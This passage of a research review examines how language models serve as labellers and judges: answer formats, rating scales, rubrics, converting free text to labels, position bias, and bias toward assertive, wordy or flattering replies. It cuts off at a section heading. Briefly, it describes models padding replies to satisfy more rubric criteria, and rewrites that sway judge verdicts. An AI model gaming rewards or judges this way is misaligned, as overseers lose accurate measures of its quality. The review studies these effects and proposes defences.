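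This result is evidence against one common way of fixing the answer, because the "rigid" method here compared fixed options. A program may still be able to read answers reliably. On a mathematics test, where the scoring program recognised different ways of writing the same expression, the conventional method was about as stable as Gemini.

A model's average score can stay stable across prompts even when its individual labels change, because the changes can cancel out. The researchers had people check the written answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 prompts. Gemma 2 was right under some wordings and wrong under others on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test. For those questions, the label in a training set would depend on which prompt was used.

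Gemini was also given the correct answer. This made its task easier than a developer's would be, because a developer converting free-text labels for new items has no correct answer to compare them with.

### Do strict formats lower accuracy?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues raised a different concern, that a strict format might make the model itself perform worse. They compared free text with three levels of restriction. The strictest forced the model to write in JSON, a format of named fields that software can read. A looser one only described the format in the prompt, and the loosest let the model answer freely and then convert its answer into the required format.

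Strict formats tended to hurt performance on reasoning tasks but could help with classification. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, Gemini 1.5 Flash did significantly better when forced to write JSON. The researchers suggested that restricting the possible answers prevented mistakes in choosing one, while free text let the model digress and produced answers that their program misread.

When the model answered freely and then converted its answer to the fixed format, the results were almost the same as with free text, apart from occasional conversion errors by a small Llama 3 model. This suggests that the harm comes from restricting the model while it works out the answer, and that the format of the final answer matters little. If so, a strict format would risk little harm on a question like "Is this comment hostile?" but more on whether a dose calculation is correct, unless the format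 leaves space for the calculation.

These were 2024 models, and DDXPlus asks for a diagnosis, so the gain there does not show that a binary question would benefit. Very few studies compare binary with open answers on training labels, and even fewer train a model on each set of labels to see which works better.

The closest test of this question uses simulated survey answers. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models short descriptions of real survey participants and had the models predict how each person had answered. The task resembles labelling because the model reads a text and assigns it to a category, and researchers can compare the result with a human answer. The study tried eight ways of getting the answer and generated 32 million predictions.

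Reading the answer from the first token did worst on most of the surveys. The table shows how much higher macro F1 was with three other methods, after adjusting for the model and the way the prompt listed the options. In the first two rows, the model wrote its reasoning and answers in JSON fields, and constrained decoding allowed only valid options. In the third, the model wrote freely, then classified its own text in the same constrained format.

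| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US social attitudes, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained choice | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015 |
| Reasoning, then constrained choice | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 |
| Free text, then classification | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 |

The constrained choice beat free text by 0.02 to 0.03 on the three voting questions, but both methods beat the first token by much more than that. On social attitudes, where the options formed a five-point scale, free text beat the constrained choice by about 0.02, and neither method was far ahead of the first token. Free text took far more computing time.

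Fixed answers were not more repeatable than free text either. The researchers reversed the order of the options and replaced their full text with letters or numbers, then used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two sets of labels, to measure how consistent the predictions were. Among the largest models, kappa was 0.76 for free text, 0.74 for the constrained choice and 0.27 for the first token. This is evidence against the general advice that fixed answers are more reliable, but the questions had three to ten options, and the results might differ for yes/no questions or pairwise choices.

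Fixed opening words helped much less here than they did for Cappelletti and colleagues. Reading the token after "My answer is" improved macro F1 by at most 0.07. The two studies used different phrases and very different questions, so it is hard to tell why.

Ahnert and colleagues also had the models write out a probability for every permitted answer. Overall, this gave the closest match to how answers were distributed within groups such as women or residents of one state. A close match for a group is weaker evidence that the probabilities were right for any single person.

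### Turning free text into labels

Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, measured how often converting free text into a label goes wrong. They collected about 2,000 answers that various models wrote to a psychological questionnaire, a school science test and a harder exam with up to ten options per question. Human annotators recorded which option, if any, the model had chosen in each answer.

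The simplest converter was a short program that counted how many words of each option appeared in the answer. It picked the option with the best match, or "none" if there was a tie or no match. The researchers compared it with four small language models trained for the task.

| Questions | Answers that fit no single option | Program right | Best trained model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological questionnaire | 10% | 96% | 90% |
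| School science | 3% | 90% | 88% |
| Harder exam | 22% | 74% | 65% |

Errors in converting free text to labels add to the labeller's own. If a labeller judges 90% of yes/no items correctly and the converter independently reverses 10% of the answers, 82% of the stored labels are correct.

Some answers that fit no option still had a fairly clear meaning. The annotators followed strict rules, under which "often" matched nothing because it could mean either of the top two points on the scale, and "4. very often" matched nothing because "very often" was number 5. A paraphrase without a number also counted as "none". Looser rules would have left fewer answers unusable but required more guessing about what the model meant.

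The 74% for the exam is probably higher than ordinary use would give. The researchers discarded answers on which their annotators disagreed, which removed 126 of about 600 exam answers but only 10 of 1,078 questionnaire answers. The discarded answers were presumably among the hardest to convert.

The problem remains even with a stronger labeller. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent model in the study, always gave a usable answer on the questionnaire and the science test, and the program read every one correctly. On the exam, 36% of its answers fitted no single option. The prompts for the first two sets included an instruction to use only the options provided, while the exam prompt just listed the options. The lack of that instruction may not fully explain the difference, because the exam questions were also harder and the answers longer, but the instruction is easy to add.

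Wang and colleagues found the opposite ranking of converters. On their models' answers to opinion questions, matching strings of text was right 55% of the time, and a Mistral model given no examples was right 35% of the time. After training on 80 hand-labelled answers, the same Mistral model reached 96%, and with 1,000 it reached 99%. The rankings may differ because Wang and colleagues trained on real answers from the models whose output they wanted to convert, whereas Stroligo and colleagues relied mainly on artificial sentences built from the options of a single questionnaire. A developer with a large set of free-text labels could therefore convert them much more accurately by labelling a small sample by hand and training the converter on it.

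In both studies, the converted answers were to questions that already had a list of options. A labeller asked only to "assess this reply" might discuss the arithmetic, the tone and the dose without giving an overall verdict, leaving a converter no verdict to extract.

### Reasoning first, then a fixed answer

Many developers combine the two formats. The labeller writes its reasoning freely, and constrained decoding applies only to the final answer. For the bicarbonate question, the output might have a "reasoning" field that can hold any text, followed by an "answer" field that can hold only "Yes" or "No". The reasoning comes first because a model writes from beginning to end, so reasoning written after the answer can't affect it.

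This removes the conversion step and lets the model work through a calculation. But it can make soft labels worse. Bai and colleagues found that reasoning pushed their labeller's probabilities towards 0 and 1.

It is less clear whether the reasoning makes the label more accurate. In the survey predictions, adding reasoning to a constrained choice slightly lowered macro F1 on all three voting questions but raised it by 0.037 on social attitudes. Ahnert and colleagues also ran two Qwen3 models with built-in reasoning on and off, and found no consistent benefit. They point to earlier research in which chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and logic. Predicting a vote from a few facts about a person gives a model little to reason through, so these results may not apply to labels that depend on checking a calculation or a proof.

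In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge yes or no whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had answered each of 600 very hard exam questions correctly. The models read each question with Gemini's answer and the verified correct answer. The researchers ran every model at low and medium reasoning effort, with three prompts of increasing detail.

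The labellers were right 96.5% of the time on average. Changing their reasoning effort altered the verdict on 2% of items but changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. On the 47 items that divided the labellers most, it altered 13.5% of verdicts but changed accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the extra reasoning introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

This doesn't show that reasoning is useless for labelling, because even the low setting allowed some. The labellers also had the correct answer, so for most items they only had to compare two answers, not solve the problem. Of the 600 items, the researchers settled only the 47 most divisive by hand. For the other 553, the reference label was whatever at least 90% of the labeller set-ups had chosen, which left little room for their accuracy to differ.

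The instructions had a larger effect than the effort. With the shortest prompt, 81% of the labellers' errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52% with the longest. The longest prompt had a step-by-step procedure for reaching the verdict, more examples and detailed rules, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff cannot tell which of these made the labellers stricter.

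## Do yes/no questions give better labels than rating scales?

A developer who wants fixed answers still has to decide how many to allow. A labeller could pass or fail a reply, put it in one of three grades, or score it from 0 to 100. The usual advice is to ask for pass or fail, but there is little evidence for it. Most studies don't ask a yes/no question, and instead either compare one scale with another or turn ratings into yes/no labels afterwards.

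### Two grades against three

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large advantage for binary labels. It tests "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests, with 20 to 43 criteria per request. Nine people supplied reference labels for 303 reports. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied".

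The models' macro F1 against the human labels was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grades and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

Their comparison doesn't establish that yes/no questions give better labels, because the researchers never asked the models a yes/no question. The models always chose among three grades, and the researchers then counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". As with the two raters whose scores matched better after a cut, this removed every disagreement between those two grades without changing any judgments.

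Macro F1, like accuracy, tends to be higher when there are fewer possible answers. If all answers are equally common, random guessing scores 0.50 with two answers and 0.33 with three. That difference of 0.17 is almost as large as the study's average gap of 0.19. Rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the binary labels score about 0.46 and the three-grade labels about 0.32. The binary labels keep some of their lead, but this correction is rough because the real grades were not equally common. A rare middle grade can also lower the three-grade score, because macro F1 gives every grade equal weight.

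The merged labels also lost some information. Without partial credit, the agents' scores fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. A partly met criterion earns half its weight, so the agents had only partly met criteria carrying roughly 12% to 16% of the available weight, if we ignore partial credit on criteria that describe mistakes. Dropping the middle grade did not change the ranking of the three agents, but it could matter more in training, where a reply that half meets a criterion would earn no more than one that ignores it.

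### Does the range of the scale matter?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared three scales but did not test a yes/no question. They took 25 items from each of six public datasets covering toxicity, sentence similarity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and chatbot replies. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored all 150 items on each scale.

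The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently stricter. If people score five replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a labeller scores them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.83.

The table compares the average human score with the average model score.

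| Scale | ICC | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0–5 scale's advantage over the 0–100 scale is small for a sample of 150 items, and it did not hold on every dataset. Agreement was highest with 0–100 for sentence similarity and with 0–10 for chatbot replies. The choice of model affected agreement more than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's scores had an ICC of 0.816 with the human average, compared with 0.596 for a small Mistral model.

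The weak result for 0–10 may have come partly from the human annotators. The six men agreed with one another less on that scale (0.836) than on the other two (about 0.90), while agreement among the six women barely changed.

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5. Their experiment therefore tested the effect of a scale's numeric range, not whether a few broad grades work better than many fine ones.

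A model's scores on one scale did not always match its scores on another. After the researchers converted the scores to a common range, a typical model's three sets had an ICC of about 0.95 for toxicity, sentence similarity and moral choices, but only 0.74 for chatbot replies. Developers who train reward models mostly need labels for chatbot replies, so they should be careful about mixing scores from different scales in one dataset.

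In a separate experiment from their yes/no test on exam answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity on four scales. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7, so the researchers converted the models' scores to that scale. The models' average error was 0.44 points when they had scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and 0.55 when they had used whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3.

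Rounding probably explains part of this. The average human rating might be 3.4, which a labeller limited to whole numbers cannot give. If rounding errors are independent of the labeller's other errors, and those other errors follow a normal distribution, rounding alone would raise an average error of 0.44 to about 0.50. This increase is roughly half the difference in average error between the finer and coarser scales.

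The scale from −3 to 3 also made toxicity scores 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models treat its midpoint, 0, as "neutral" instead of halfway to the most toxic. The number of grades cannot be the cause, because the scale from 1 to 7 has just as many. Explaining each number in the prompt reduced the problem. Switching between the other scales moved a labeller's average toxicity score by only 0.07 points.

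These experiments support describing each number on a scale more strongly than they support choosing a particular range, such as 0–5 or 0–100. They also show that the best labeller on one scale may not be the best on another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of ten models at rating sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale.

### A yes/no question against a score with a cut-off

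Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation RAND compared yes/no questions with scores in *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*. Their tool, Muse, labels interviews, social-media posts and other texts by theme. GPT-4o read short excerpts and either said whether a theme applied ("Yes" or "No") or rated the theme's relevance from 1 to 10.

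A developer who needs yes/no labels must choose a cut-off for the scores. For each theme, the researchers picked the cut-off that gave the highest Cohen's kappa with the human labels.

Ten pairs of set-ups in their results differed only in the answer format. Scores had the higher kappa in seven pairs and yes/no answers in three. Scores led by 0.01 on average and by 0.03 at most, but each kappa had a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.11. The two formats were therefore about equally good on this test.

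The test also favoured the scores, because Matveyenko and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the same human labels they used to compute kappa. In a later test with more themes, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.536 with a separate cut-off for each theme but 0.461 with one cut-off for all. That 0.075 difference is much larger than any lead the scores had over yes/no answers. A developer without human labels to set the cut-offs might therefore do no better with scores than with yes/no answers, and could do worse.

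A score lets the developer change the cut-off later without running the labeller again. A team looking for every possible mention of a theme can accept lower scores than one that wants only clear cases. But the best single cut-off depends on the model. It was 8 for GPT-4.1, 9 for GPT-5 and 10 for a smaller Nemotron model, so a score of 8 doesn't mean the same thing from every model.

A yes/no question can offer flexibility similar to that of a rating scale if the developer keeps the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Matveyenko and colleagues converted these probabilities to scores from 1 to 10. With adjustable cut-offs, these scores matched human labels better than plain yes/no answers did, but not as well as the scores the model wrote itself.

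Clear definitions mattered more than the choice of format. Themes that depended on sentiment or intent, such as whether a tweet was offensive, averaged a kappa of 0.23. For the 11 themes with clear definitions, the averaged scores of three stronger models reached 0.71. This gap is many times larger than the one between yes/no answers and scores, although the definitions may not explain all of it because the models and texts also differ.

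A yes/no question also has a cut-off, but the labeller sets it and the developer cannot see it, so the two formats can appear to contradict each other. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, gave three OpenAI models the statement "Business model A is better than business model B". The models responded 20 times in each of three formats: yes or no, a five-point scale of agreement, and a probability from 0 to 100.

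GPT-4o mini almost always answered "No" to the yes/no question, which made its binary labels highly repeatable, but it leaned towards agreeing with the statement in the other two formats. Another model, o4-mini, was more consistent across formats.

The experiment had no reference label, so it cannot show which of GPT-4o mini's answers was right. The answers may be consistent, because a model that considers the statement 60% likely to be true might answer "Yes" only when it is nearly certain. The experiment also used a single pair of business models, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often. Because the statement compares two items, the result may not apply to yes/no questions about one item.

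### Splitting one judgment into many questions

"Is this a good report?" forces a labeller to weigh accuracy, completeness and style in a single answer. A rubric avoids this by asking narrow questions. Sharma and colleagues score theirs much as Gunjal and colleagues did, but add partial credit and negative weights for mistakes:

score = sum of (weight × credit) / sum of the positive weights

The credit is 1 for a satisfied criterion, 0.5 for a partly satisfied one and 0 otherwise. Weights run from −5 to +5, and criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory. A criterion with a negative weight describes a mistake, so it is satisfied when the report contains that mistake.

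Suppose someone asks for a comparison of a heat pump and a gas boiler for an old house, with a recommendation. A labeller might judge two reports like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one of the two | +5 | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Compares running costs over ten years | +4 | Partly | Satisfied |
| Explains how poor insulation affects a heat pump | +3 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
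| Gives a source for every price | +2 | Partly | Satisfied |
| Avoids technical jargon | +1 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Relies on a subsidy that does not exist | −4 | Satisfied | Not satisfied |

The positive weights add up to 15. Report 1 earns 12 points (5 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 1) and loses 4 for the imaginary subsidy, so it scores 8/15, or 0.53. Report 2 scores 10/15, or 0.67.

If the labeller can answer only "yes" or "no", the score depends on how it treats half-met criteria. Report 1's score falls to 5/15 (0.33) if they count as "no" and rises to 11/15 (0.73), above Report 2's, if they count as "yes". A binary rubric should therefore include a rule for these cases or, better, split the criterion into questions that can each have a clear answer, such as "Does the report compare running costs?" and "Does the comparison cover ten years?"

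The main statistical argument for splitting a rating into several yes/no questions is that random errors partly cancel out. Suppose one report meets 60% of its criteria, another meets 40%, and the labeller gets 15% of its answers wrong. If the criteria have equal weight and the errors are independent, the better report scores higher about 73% of the time with five criteria and about 92% with 25, counting ties as half.

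Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. Suppose the labeller recognises every criterion a report meets, but also credits 40% of those the report fails. The two reports would then have expected scores of 0.76 and 0.64. Asking more questions would make the scores more stable, but the expected gap would stay at 0.12 instead of the true 0.20.

For ResearchRubrics, even the merged binary labels fell 12 to 17 percentage points short of the best agreement between people. Sharma and colleagues compare their result with *HealthBench*, a 2025 medical benchmark that also uses rubrics. The labeller there had a macro F1 of 0.709 against human judgments. Their figures are slightly higher, but the two benchmarks have different criteria and answers, so the comparison doesn't show which labeller was better.

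The wording of the criteria had a clearer effect. Adding a few short examples to each criterion, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 with two grades and by 0.03 to 0.04 with three. The researchers also had a language model expand each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, with more definitions, details and examples. This lowered macro F1 with two grades from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, not far above guessing.

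Sharma and colleagues think the expansion shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the human labels still referred to the original wording, people and models were applying different criteria. A longer criterion can also contain several requirements, so it can be only partly met, which narrow questions are supposed to prevent.

### Splitting medical answers by sentence

Splitting can also make labels less consistent. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians judge 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third written by doctors and the rest by GPT-4 and a Llama model. The physicians rated correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks, sometimes for the whole answer and sometimes for up to six of its sentences one at a time. This method splits the answer itself, unlike a rubric, which splits the standard into criteria.

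The physicians used five-point scales. The researchers reduced these to three grades and also combined the sentence ratings into a yes/no label for each answer. An answer counted as correct only if none of the rated sentences was incorrect, but it counted as relevant if at least one sentence was relevant. The table shows the physicians' agreement with one another, with a range for the two ways of using the sentence ratings.

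| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

The figures are Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement as if raters guessed each label equally often. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it doesn't adjust for how common each label is. The physicians rated nearly every sentence as correct, so some of the improvement on correctness may reflect how rare mistakes were.

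Bologna and colleagues suggest that splitting an answer works when each part contains the evidence needed to judge it. A physician can check one sentence against medical knowledge, but may need the whole answer to see why the sentence is relevant. A single sentence also can't show that the answer lacks a warning, which may explain why agreement on risks stayed low in both formats.

The researchers also gave the two sets of instructions to GPT-4o. With three grades per sentence, its agreement with the physicians rose on correctness and risks but fell on relevance. When they combined its sentence ratings into yes/no labels, agreement fell on all three qualities.

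Part of the problem may be how the yes/no judgements are combined. If a labeller wrongly rejects 5% of correct sentences, and its errors are independent, it will reject 26% of answers made up of six correct sentences, because a single error is enough. Averaging the six judgements would lower the score by only 5% on average. Rejecting an answer for a single failure makes sense when mistakes are dangerous, but it requires a much more accurate labeller than a weighted score does.

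Rating answers sentence by sentence seemed to reduce the influence of length. The doctors' answers, which were shorter than the models', scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated them as a whole and 0.99 when physicians rated them sentence by sentence. The models' answers scored above 0.9 both ways. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians who rated whole answers mistook extra detail for greater correctness.

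Judging six sentences took the physicians about 460 seconds per answer, nearly twice as long as judging the whole answer. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with those based on six, so the researchers recommend judging a sample of sentences when expert time is scarce.

### Objections to scoring from a list

A rubric doesn't cover anything its author forgot to include. In ResearchRubrics, many criteria covered points that the request did not mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment. Missing these unstated requirements and failing to combine information from several sources together accounted for 45% to 50% of the agents' failures. A rubric that only repeated the user's instructions would have missed many of these failures.

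The usual remedy is to have experts write and review the criteria, which is expensive. The whole benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request. That may be acceptable for a test that many developers will reuse, but it is impractical for a training set with tens of thousands of prompts. Having models write the criteria would be much cheaper, and it could still work despite the failed attempt to expand human criteria. But that failure gives developers good reason to check model-written criteria against human judgments before using them.

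A rubric can work better than a general question when omissions are foreseeable. A labeller asked "Does the answer communicate risks?" must work out which risks the answer should have mentioned, whereas "Does the answer warn against taking this drug during pregnancy?" names the risk. For this reason, Bologna and colleagues suggest that future studies try checklists of risks.

The weights are also open to challenge, because they are someone's opinion of how much each fault matters relative to the others. If the imaginary subsidy in the heating example had a weight of −1 instead of −4, Report 1 would score 0.73 and beat Report 2. Each report also fails a mandatory requirement, which the totals don't show. Report 1 relies on false information, and Report 2 never makes the recommendation the user asked for.

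Sharma and colleagues address this by defining each level of importance in words and reporting mandatory criteria separately from optional ones. A developer could also require a reply to pass every mandatory criterion before it earns points for optional ones. Good style then couldn't make up for a dangerous error, but a single wrong label on a mandatory criterion would affect the score much more. In ResearchRubrics, at least, model labels matched human labels more often on mandatory criteria than on optional ones.

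Overlapping questions can give one quality more weight than the rubric's author intended. Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two business models was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea and which was better written. The answers to the first two questions were almost identical, while the third differed from both by 12 to 13 percentage points. In a rubric, the first two could therefore act as a single criterion with double weight. They would also tend to share errors, so adding both would cancel fewer random mistakes than adding two unrelated questions. A developer can check which criteria nearly always get the same answer across a varied sample, then merge them or reduce their weights.

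Asking about each label separately can also hide the fact that the labels exclude one another. Matveyenko and colleagues used a dataset of tweets about Catalan independence, in which human annotators had labelled every tweet "in favour", "against" or "neutral". The model considered these labels one at a time, without being told that exactly one had to apply, and it performed poorly. A labeller answering three separate yes/no questions could accept all three labels or reject them all. A single question with three permitted answers avoids this.

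The most serious concern for training is that a model may learn to meet more of the listed criteria without becoming more useful, because each extra topic in a reply is another chance to meet one. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports from the Google and OpenAI agents tended to score higher, with correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.28. Google's agent averaged about 7,500 words per report, OpenAI's 6,300 and Perplexity's 1,800, and their overall scores followed the same order.

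Some of the relationship between length and score is legitimate, because a report that covers more of the necessary points is usually longer. Negative criteria can discourage padding, and ResearchRubrics prompts the labeller to quote the report as evidence, which makes unsupported credit easier to spot. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards length could affect even narrow questions. They suggest testing for it by changing a report's length while keeping its information the same.

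## When does a forced choice make labels worse?

A forced choice makes the model label every item, even when two replies are equally good, a text doesn't contain the answer, or a comment fits both labels. In such cases, the model's choice often depends on something unrelated to the question, such as which reply came first or which one sounds more confident. Once stored, these labels look the same as labels for clear cases.

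### Position bias

Position bias affects pairwise choices. Lee and colleagues measured it by having PaLM 2 compare each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position both times, and therefore a different summary.

| Labeller | Same position picked twice | Position it usually picked in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, large | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2, small | 21% | Second (91%) |
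| PaLM 2, extra small | 56% | Second (99%) |

The direction of the bias differs even within one family of models, so a developer can't correct it with a general rule such as discounting the first reply. If a developer labels each pair once, in random order, the better summary is in the favoured position only half the time. The extra-small model would then mislabel about 28% of pairs because of position bias alone, and the large one about 9%. If the order is not random, for example because a new chatbot's reply always comes first, all of these errors favour the same chatbot.

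Newer models vary widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 labellers on MT-Bench, a set of questions with replies from several chatbots. It showed each pair of replies in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 0.5. An unbiased labeller scores 0, and one that always picks the same position scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125 and the small Qwen 3 8B 0.192. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 would score below 0.05, but neither did. On the same measure, the three PaLM 2 models would score about 0.08, 0.09 and 0.27. The tasks differ, but cheap recent models don't seem clearly less biased than a large model from 2023.

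A labeller can score near zero even when order affects its answers. If it picks the first position in both orders on 10% of pairs, and the second position in both orders on another 10%, it scores 0 although order decided a fifth of its answers. In the summary comparisons in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first position in both orders on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second in both orders on 68 pairs and the first on 38, which gave it almost no overall bias, although its answers on those pairs still depended on the order.

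Counting every verdict that changes with the order avoids this problem. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the order changed the verdict on 25% of 1,120 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 76% for Llama 3 with 8 billion.

Allowing ties doesn't make verdicts consistent either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot replies that contained advertising and could declare a tie. On average, 31% of their verdicts were inconsistent when the replies swapped places, and the best model's rate was 24%. Some of these changes may have been between a tie and a preference, which is less serious than a reversal.

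The order of the replies affects the label most when they are close in quality. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), models compared texts that people had already scored, and showed position bias mostly on pairs with similar human scores. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), draws the same conclusion from earlier research.

### What reversing the order repairs

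If position has a constant effect, averaging the labeller's probabilities over both orders gives a label that favours the reply the labeller prefers on content. Suppose a labeller would give reply A a probability of 0.73 on its content alone, which is a log odds of 1, and that coming first adds 2 to a reply's log odds and coming second subtracts 2. Reply A then gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. The average is 0.61, so the soft label still favours A, but less strongly than it should. Averaging the log odds instead would recover the original 0.73. Real position effects are probably less regular, since they vary with the difficulty of the pair.

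A developer with only hard labels cannot resolve a contradiction by averaging. *Peering Through Preferences* recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after the two responses were swapped, and 47% of the model's comparisons were ties. These had to be left out when training a reward model on the choices, because the training method needed a winner. Close pairs produce the most contradictions, so this filtering mainly removes examples of small differences in quality.

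Reversing the order of two replies cannot remove a bias towards a feature of the replies themselves, such as length. A labeller that favours long replies will choose the longer one in both orders, and this consistency will make the label look trustworthy. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that labellers' consistency did not track how well their rankings matched human rankings.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue that collecting more comparisons will not remove such biases. They propose a statistical model that combines pairwise choices with scores and estimates the quality of the replies together with the effects of position, length and each labeller's severity. The survey describes another approach, which trains the labeller by rewarding verdicts that are correct and stay the same when the order of the replies is swapped.

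### Confident, wordy and flattering replies

A pairwise choice can draw attention to irrelevant differences. Suppose a developer asks a model which of two medical replies recommends the safer dose. Reply A reads, "Give the full 780 mEq. This is the established treatment." Reply B reads, "A first dose of about 150 mEq is usually reasonable." Reply A sounds more confident, which is one of the most visible differences between the two but is no evidence that its dose is safe.

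*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how strongly such features affect pairwise choices and scores from 1 to 7. The labellers were four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. For pairwise choices, the labeller could answer "A" or "B", or "C" for a tie, and the researchers combined the results from showing each pair in both orders. The published prompts also told the labellers to ignore length.

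In the first experiment, the labellers judged pairs of replies from MT-Bench. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing reply to make it more assertive, more complex and wordy, or more flattering, with instructions to keep all its facts and mistakes. The researchers counted how often the rewritten reply won when the labellers judged the pair again.

| Rewrite | Pairwise choices that flipped | Preferences from scores that flipped |
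|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger models were not reliably better. Averaged over the three rewrites, pairwise choices flipped 33% of the time for the small Llama model and 38% for the large one, but 38% for the small Qwen model and 32% for the large one.

In the second experiment, the researchers wrote prompts with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a set number of paragraphs or a list of required keywords. They compared replies that followed all three instructions but differed in tone or wordiness. The labeller only had to judge how well each reply followed the instructions, so the right answer was always a tie.

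| Labeller | Pairwise choices that tied | Scores that tied |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model (3B) | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Small Qwen model (3B) | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Large Llama model (70B) | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Large Qwen model (72B) | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The labellers were allowed to declare a tie but almost never did, and GPT-5 also rarely did in Landesberg's comparisons. A tie option therefore gives little protection unless the developer checks that the labeller uses it.

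The third experiment compared a reply that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or all of them. Both pairwise choices and scores usually identified the better reply when the tone was neutral. When the researchers made the worse reply assertive, the two large models' pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that reply broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the scores barely changed.

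Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit this weakness. They ranked the six chatbots in MT-Bench by the labellers' verdicts, then made the replies of the bottom three more assertive. Those three rose considerably in the ranking based on pairwise choices and much less in the ranking based on scores.

The results are strong evidence that these four labellers were easier to distract when they compared replies, but weaker evidence about current labellers, because the models date from 2024 and did not reason before answering. The researchers left out GPT models, partly because they had produced or rewritten the replies and partly because they had a strong position bias. The experiment measured changes in the verdict, not accuracy, so a flip on MT-Bench is not always an error. Some of the original pairs must have been close, and rewording a reply can change a close verdict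 even if the reply's tone stays the same.

The rewrites may also have had little effect on scores partly because the scores are coarse. The researchers computed each score as a weighted average over the seven points. Such averages almost never match exactly, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties. If a labeller gives most replies a 6, its scores won't reflect a change in tone, but they will also miss many real differences. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two replies that it had scored the same. Scores in the third experiment did reflect a broken instruction, but that is a much larger difference than the one between two good replies.

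Tripathi and colleagues recommend using scores to judge whether a reply is correct and follows instructions. Pairwise choices remain useful for small differences in quality if the developer tests whether the labeller is distracted by features such as a confident tone. That test is simple to copy. The developer rewrites the losing replies in a sample of pairs to sound more confident, then counts how many of them now win.

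### Ratings and choices that disagree

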